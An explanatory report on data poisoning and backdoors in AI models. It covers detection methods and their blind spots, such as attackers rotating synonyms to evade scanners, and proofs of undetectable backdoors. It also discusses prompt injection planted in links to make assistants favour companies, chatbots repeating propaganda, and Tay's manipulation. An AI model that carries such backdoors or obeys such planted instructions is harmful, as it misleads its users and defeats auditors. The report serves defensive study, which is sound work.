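The auditor has to specify in advance which kinds of flaw to look for and provide suitable prompts. The main tests covered three well-known kinds, and the researchers searched for the same kinds they had planted. As with liveness checks, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned, there would be about 10 correct alarms and 73 false ones, although 27 tests are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely.

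### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Some poisoning has no trigger. For example, an attacker might want a model to mention a certain product whenever someone asks for a poem, but behave normally on other tasks. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this kind of poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model.

The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks. She gives the suspect model and its base model the same prompts and text, measures how much their next-token predictions differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so she collects 90 responses to each of these tasks from each model. She flags the suspect model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of its responses and in none of the base model's. One poisoned model used the word "Guatemala" in 87 per cent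 of its verses. Another used "Birds" in 92 per cent of its verses but escaped detection because the base model also wrote about birds.

The method named the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Many of the models it missed had hardly learned the planted behaviour. It identified 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60 per cent of the time. This higher rate is partly due to the researchers using the same 60 per cent threshold to define a successful attack and to raise an alarm.

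The auditor's list has to include the right task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method declared 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models clean. Rewording the test prompts reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks. An attacker can also rotate between several names for the same thing, so that no single phrase appears often enough to be detected. One attack with five alternative names succeeded and went undetected.

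Access to the models' parameters did not help much. Comparing predictions put the right task in the top three for 73 of the Llama models, while the two comparisons of internal activity did so for only 25 and 29. The researchers also tried a trigger-reconstruction method that Bullwinkel and co-workers published in 2026. It flagged two of four models that had a trigger, but none of 18 poisoned without one.

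| Method | What the auditor can see | What she must supply | Correct results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search in *ToxScreen* | The model's parameters and outputs | The bad behaviour, and candidates that include the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate given |
| CodeScan | Outputs only | The kinds of security flaw, with prompts | 81 of 84 models | 2 of 27 |
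| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs and token probabilities of the model and its base model | A list of tasks that includes the right one | 117 of 216 models | 1 of 30 |

The success rates are not comparable because each study used a different kind of poison. In all three, the auditor already knew a good deal about what the attacker might have done.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot completely solve the problem if the attacker trains the model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under assumptions common in cryptography.

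The first construction works with any classifier. The trainer adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in tiny details such as the last digits of the pixel values. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. The trainer has the secret key, so she can slightly alter any picture to make it pass the check. A tester without the key cannot do this and will never see the model differ from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge the signatures and that the tester can only query the model. Someone who examined the parameters might notice the added part.

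The second construction also withstands an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. In one, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The malicious trainer chooses these numbers so that they contain a secret pattern but look random to everyone else. She then trains the rest of the model as usual on clean data. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption. The paper gives a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, under a different but similar assumption.

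The attacker here controls the training itself, and so has far more power than someone who can only plant documents on the web. The second proof also does not extend to the large networks in use today. It is therefore compatible with the successes of the three scanners, which were tested on backdoors learned from poisoned data. The proof still means that a clean scan cannot establish that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a model's developer used no data known to be compromised, but such a certificate would not help against the second construction, which uses genuine data.

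### The duty in European law

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not set how many poisoned examples a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack.

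High-risk systems include those that identify people remotely by their faces. The Act excludes systems that only confirm someone's identity to let them into a building, so this duty probably would not cover the office lock.

The duties for such listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including remote face identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

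## Recorded uses outside the laboratory

In the best-documented crimes against face recognition systems, the offenders submitted false pictures or videos of faces to identity checks, without calculating a perturbation or poisoning a training set.

### False faces in tax and bank fraud

From 2018, two people in China used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices, which first required passing the face check of a government-run identity system. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which relays a state newspaper's account of the prosecutors' case, reports that they bought personal details and high-definition photographs on the black market. They turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. In a data injection attack, they then fed the system a video in place of the camera's picture.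 The face belonged to the right person, and the movements were predictable enough to prepare in advance.

The invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan, or about US$76 million, but the newspaper says only that the group made millions of yuan. Some later accounts treat the face value as the pair's earnings. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says that the two "allegedly netted" the full 500 million. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), a database entry based on a case study in MITRE ATLAS, says they collected $77 million. It also lists the case under "Adversarial Example", although none of these accounts describes a calculated perturbation.

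ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Some of its case studies are tests rather than crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE's own staff used a physical attack to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that another case study came from the biometrics company iProov, whose staff passed an identity check under a false name in a test environment. Counting ATLAS entries therefore overestimates how often criminals use these attacks.

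A Dutch case has stronger evidence behind it because a court examined it. In June 2026, judges in Amsterdam sentenced a 34-year-old man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports the court's finding that he used face images with manipulated biometric features that made the bank's system accept them. Prosecutors described the attack as injecting false biometric data. Other criminals then used the accounts to defraud people. The man claimed that he did not know about the fraud at first and downloaded the files on his phone only later. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that, before sentencing him, the judges postponed their verdict so that investigators could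 examine when and how the files got there.

The bank discovered the scheme because the man made a careless mistake. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The bank had opened an account based on that application.

Spanish police announced a similar case in August 2026, but so far it has led only to an arrest. They accuse a man in Murcia of using software to alter his face during video calls to a company that issues digital certificates. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 people. The company had already flagged a series of suspicious requests, and in one call the software failed for a moment and showed his real face. Police have not said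 how many attempts succeeded. Because the checks were video calls, he may have been trying to deceive an employee rather than a recognition model.

Companies that sell identity checks see many more attempts than courts do, but their figures are harder to verify. Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification* relays a report by the firms Liminal and Unico that divides fraud cases into physical presentation attacks (30.9 per cent), simple injection attacks (45.8 per cent) and advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors (23.3 per cent). These add up to 100 per cent, so the report has no separate category for calculated patterns. A fraudster wearing printed frames would presumably count as a presentation attack, if the frames were noticed.

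### Instructions planted by ordinary companies

Some attacks on language models come from legitimate businesses. In 2026 Microsoft looked for hidden instructions in AI-related web links that people had received by email. The links were attached to buttons offering an AI summary of a page, and they contained instructions for the reader's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

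Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it is prompt injection aimed at an assistant's memory and does not change the model's parameters. Microsoft counted attempts, and said that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its search covered only links in emails, so it would have missed similar instructions elsewhere on the web.

### Tay and the ByteDance intern

The best-known case of people corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, and users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Tay is often cited as an example of data poisoning, and Barreno and colleagues had warned ten years earlier about systems like it that learn from whatever their users send.

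It is less clear how much Tay had learned. It produced some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not publish the records that would show which posts came from changed parameters and which were repetition. The incident therefore shows that strangers can make a public chatbot misbehave by coordinating their messages, but it is weak evidence about poisoning.

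The ByteDance case involved direct access. In October 2024 the Chinese company, which owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. According to online rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its products or main language models. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

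This is still only an accusation by an employer that had reasons both to blame the intern and to play down the damage. The company accused him of interfering with training tasks, which may not have involved altering any training examples. If the account is accurate, hashes and signatures on the dataset would not have stopped him, because he could have disrupted training without changing the data. Limiting who could change the training code and having a second person review each change would have been more useful.

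### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, and researchers suspect that the operators publish largely for AI systems. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that researchers in one study called the network a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation, and that the Atlantic Council found in a follow-up that popular chatbots cite its sites.

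Measurements of the effect differ. In early 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About 33 per cent of the answers repeated the claim. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site.

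The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Its figure therefore applies to people who ask about one of these stories, possibly with bad intentions, and can't be read as the share of false answers in ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly when reliable sources had written little on a subject, and they attribute the references to this lack of information rather than to successful manipulation.

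Neither figure shows that the models learned the propaganda in training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it has usually found the article through a web search while answering. The chatbot's operator can prevent this by blocking the site, but a claim learned in training would remain in the model's parameters.

Researchers could test whether a model learned the network's false stories in training or found them through search by asking it the same questions with search on and off. With search off, it should not be able to repeat a false story invented after its training data were collected. If it repeats the network's older stories more often than similar false ones that the network never published, that would be evidence that it learned them from the network. Researchers would have to choose the comparison stories carefully, because a model can also repeat a false claim that appeared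 in many other places.

### Poisoning as self-defence

Some people poison data to protect themselves. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in 2020 for people who did not want companies such as Clearview AI to build face recognition systems from their online photographs. Before a user posts her pictures, the program adds small changes that people hardly notice but that shift the embedding, the numerical representation of her face that a recognition system computes, away from her real one. Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022.

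In the toy example of the office lock, an ordinary photograph of Anna had the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the lock accepted a similarity above 0.5. Suppose a surveillance company downloads a protected picture of her and stores it as (0, 0.8, 0.6). When a camera later takes an ordinary picture of her on the street, the similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the system doesn't recognise her. But if the company has also stored an unprotected photograph that a friend posted, with the embedding (1, 0, 0), its similarity to the street picture is 0.8, and a system that checks every stored picture will recognise her.

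The case for Fawkes is that people can use it without anyone's permission, so they do not have to wait for a law or trust a company that took their pictures without asking. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that the user has to choose a perturbation once, while the company can keep the picture and try new models on it for years. If a later model gives Anna's protected picture the embedding (1, 0, 0), it will recognise her on the street, and she can no longer change the company's copy.

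"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested two ways a company could defeat Fawkes and LowKey, programs that perturb pictures to protect people from face recognition. In one experiment, the company ignored the protection and switched to a newer face recognition model, which could undo protection calculated against older ones. In the other, it used the public programs to perturb its own pictures and trained a network to recognise people despite the changes. This adversarial training produced a network that resisted the perturbations. The company could also detect which new pictures had been through the programs.

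These results seriously weaken the claim that Fawkes protects a photograph permanently. Fawkes may still delay recognition, or prevent it if a company uses an old model, but users cannot tell which models a company will use later. A false sense of security can also harm users if it leads them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

Nightshade, which some of the same researchers released in January 2024, is meant for artists whose work AI companies use without permission. It can alter a picture captioned "dog" so that people still see a dog but an image generator trained on it learns features of a cat. This resembles feature collision, but it targets a whole concept rather than a single picture. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 such pictures corrupted the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's response to a chosen prompt.

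In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a method that identified pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy in their tests and could remove much of the perturbation. An artist still achieves her aim if the developer discards the detected pictures, because the model does not learn from her work, but she gains nothing if the developer cleans them and trains on them anyway. Nightshade's designers say they want to make training on unlicensed art more expensive, and an extra filtering step adds only slightly to the expense.

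In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement whose supporters hope to damage AI models in general by filling future training data with misleading or corrupted material. The article treats this as both a protest and a security problem, and warns of collateral damage. Posting nonsense does not protect the poster's own pictures, as using Fawkes is meant to, and any harm would fall on everyone who relies on the model.

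The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor rely on a rare trigger. The activists in this movement would probably need many more to make a model worse at ordinary questions, because the training data also contains a great deal of accurate writing on the same subjects. Their text would also first have to pass the developer's filters.

### Whether real attackers calculate anything

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on attacks that criminals rarely need. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no evidence of a real incident that involved gradients or was caused by adversarial examples.

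The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, so experts had to check them by hand. The great majority differed from anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that criminals had been using for decades.

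Their main explanation is that criminals choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. Research papers usually measure effort by the number of queries to the model, which leaves out human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The Chinese tax fraud fits this explanation, since the offenders could buy photographs and had no reason to calculate a pattern.

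Complete systems also make calculated attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where the first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the attacker has to get past every layer without immediate feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients of a network intrusion detector's model nor query it freely. The paper repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients in a real intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

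The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers looked at pages that had left the detector uncertain. An attacker who calculated a perturbation well would try to make the detector confident that her page was harmless, and a page that succeeded would never have reached the experts. The old tricks the experts found may therefore be typical of attacks that partly succeed. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

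Asking only about gradients could also miss some attacks of this kind, because an attacker can calculate a perturbation without one. Sharif and colleagues did so against Face++ in 2016 by testing many colours and keeping the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly considers an attacker who uses random changes instead of gradients.

Others object that the most successful attacks would go unrecorded. A surveillance system that fails to recognise someone in printed glasses triggers no alert, and neither does an unused backdoor. ExecutiveGov warns that the effects of poisoned data may not appear until much later, when the AI is in use in the field.

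This objection is much stronger for dodging and poisoning than for impersonation. Someone who impersonates a bank customer usually leaves a victim who complains or an account that investigators can trace, as in the Dutch case. If calculated patterns were common in financial fraud, police would probably have found some on seized phones and computers by now. A person who only avoids recognition leaves no victim, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that dodging is rare. But the objection doesn't show that hidden attacks are common either, since there would also be no recorded cases if nobody had tried.

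### Evidence that would settle it

Operators of face recognition systems could keep the pictures from identity checks that later turned out to be fraudulent and run them through several independent models. A pattern calculated to fool one model often works best against that model. If only one model matches a picture to the victim, investigators have a reason to look for such a pattern, although an ordinary recognition error can produce the same result. They would then need a picture of the suspect without the accessory, or the files used to make the accessory.

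Phishing researchers could repeat the 2022 study with a random sample of all the pages that a detector accepted, including those it was confident about. This would be expensive because experts would have to examine many harmless pages to find a few attacks, but the sample would no longer exclude the attacks that worked best.

For poisoning, developers would have to keep their training data and let outsiders search them. A search that finds nothing means little unless the searchers know how much they would have missed. They can measure this by having someone else hide harmless test examples in a copy of the data. If a search finds each attack with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of N attacks is:

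P(no attack found) = (1 − d)ᴺ

If the searchers find 60 per cent of the test examples, the chance that they would miss all of four real attacks is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, so finding none would be good evidence that there were fewer than four. If they find only 1 per cent, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing every one of 100 real attacks. The calculation assumes that real attacks are as easy to find as the test examples, but a capable attacker would try to make theirs harder to find.
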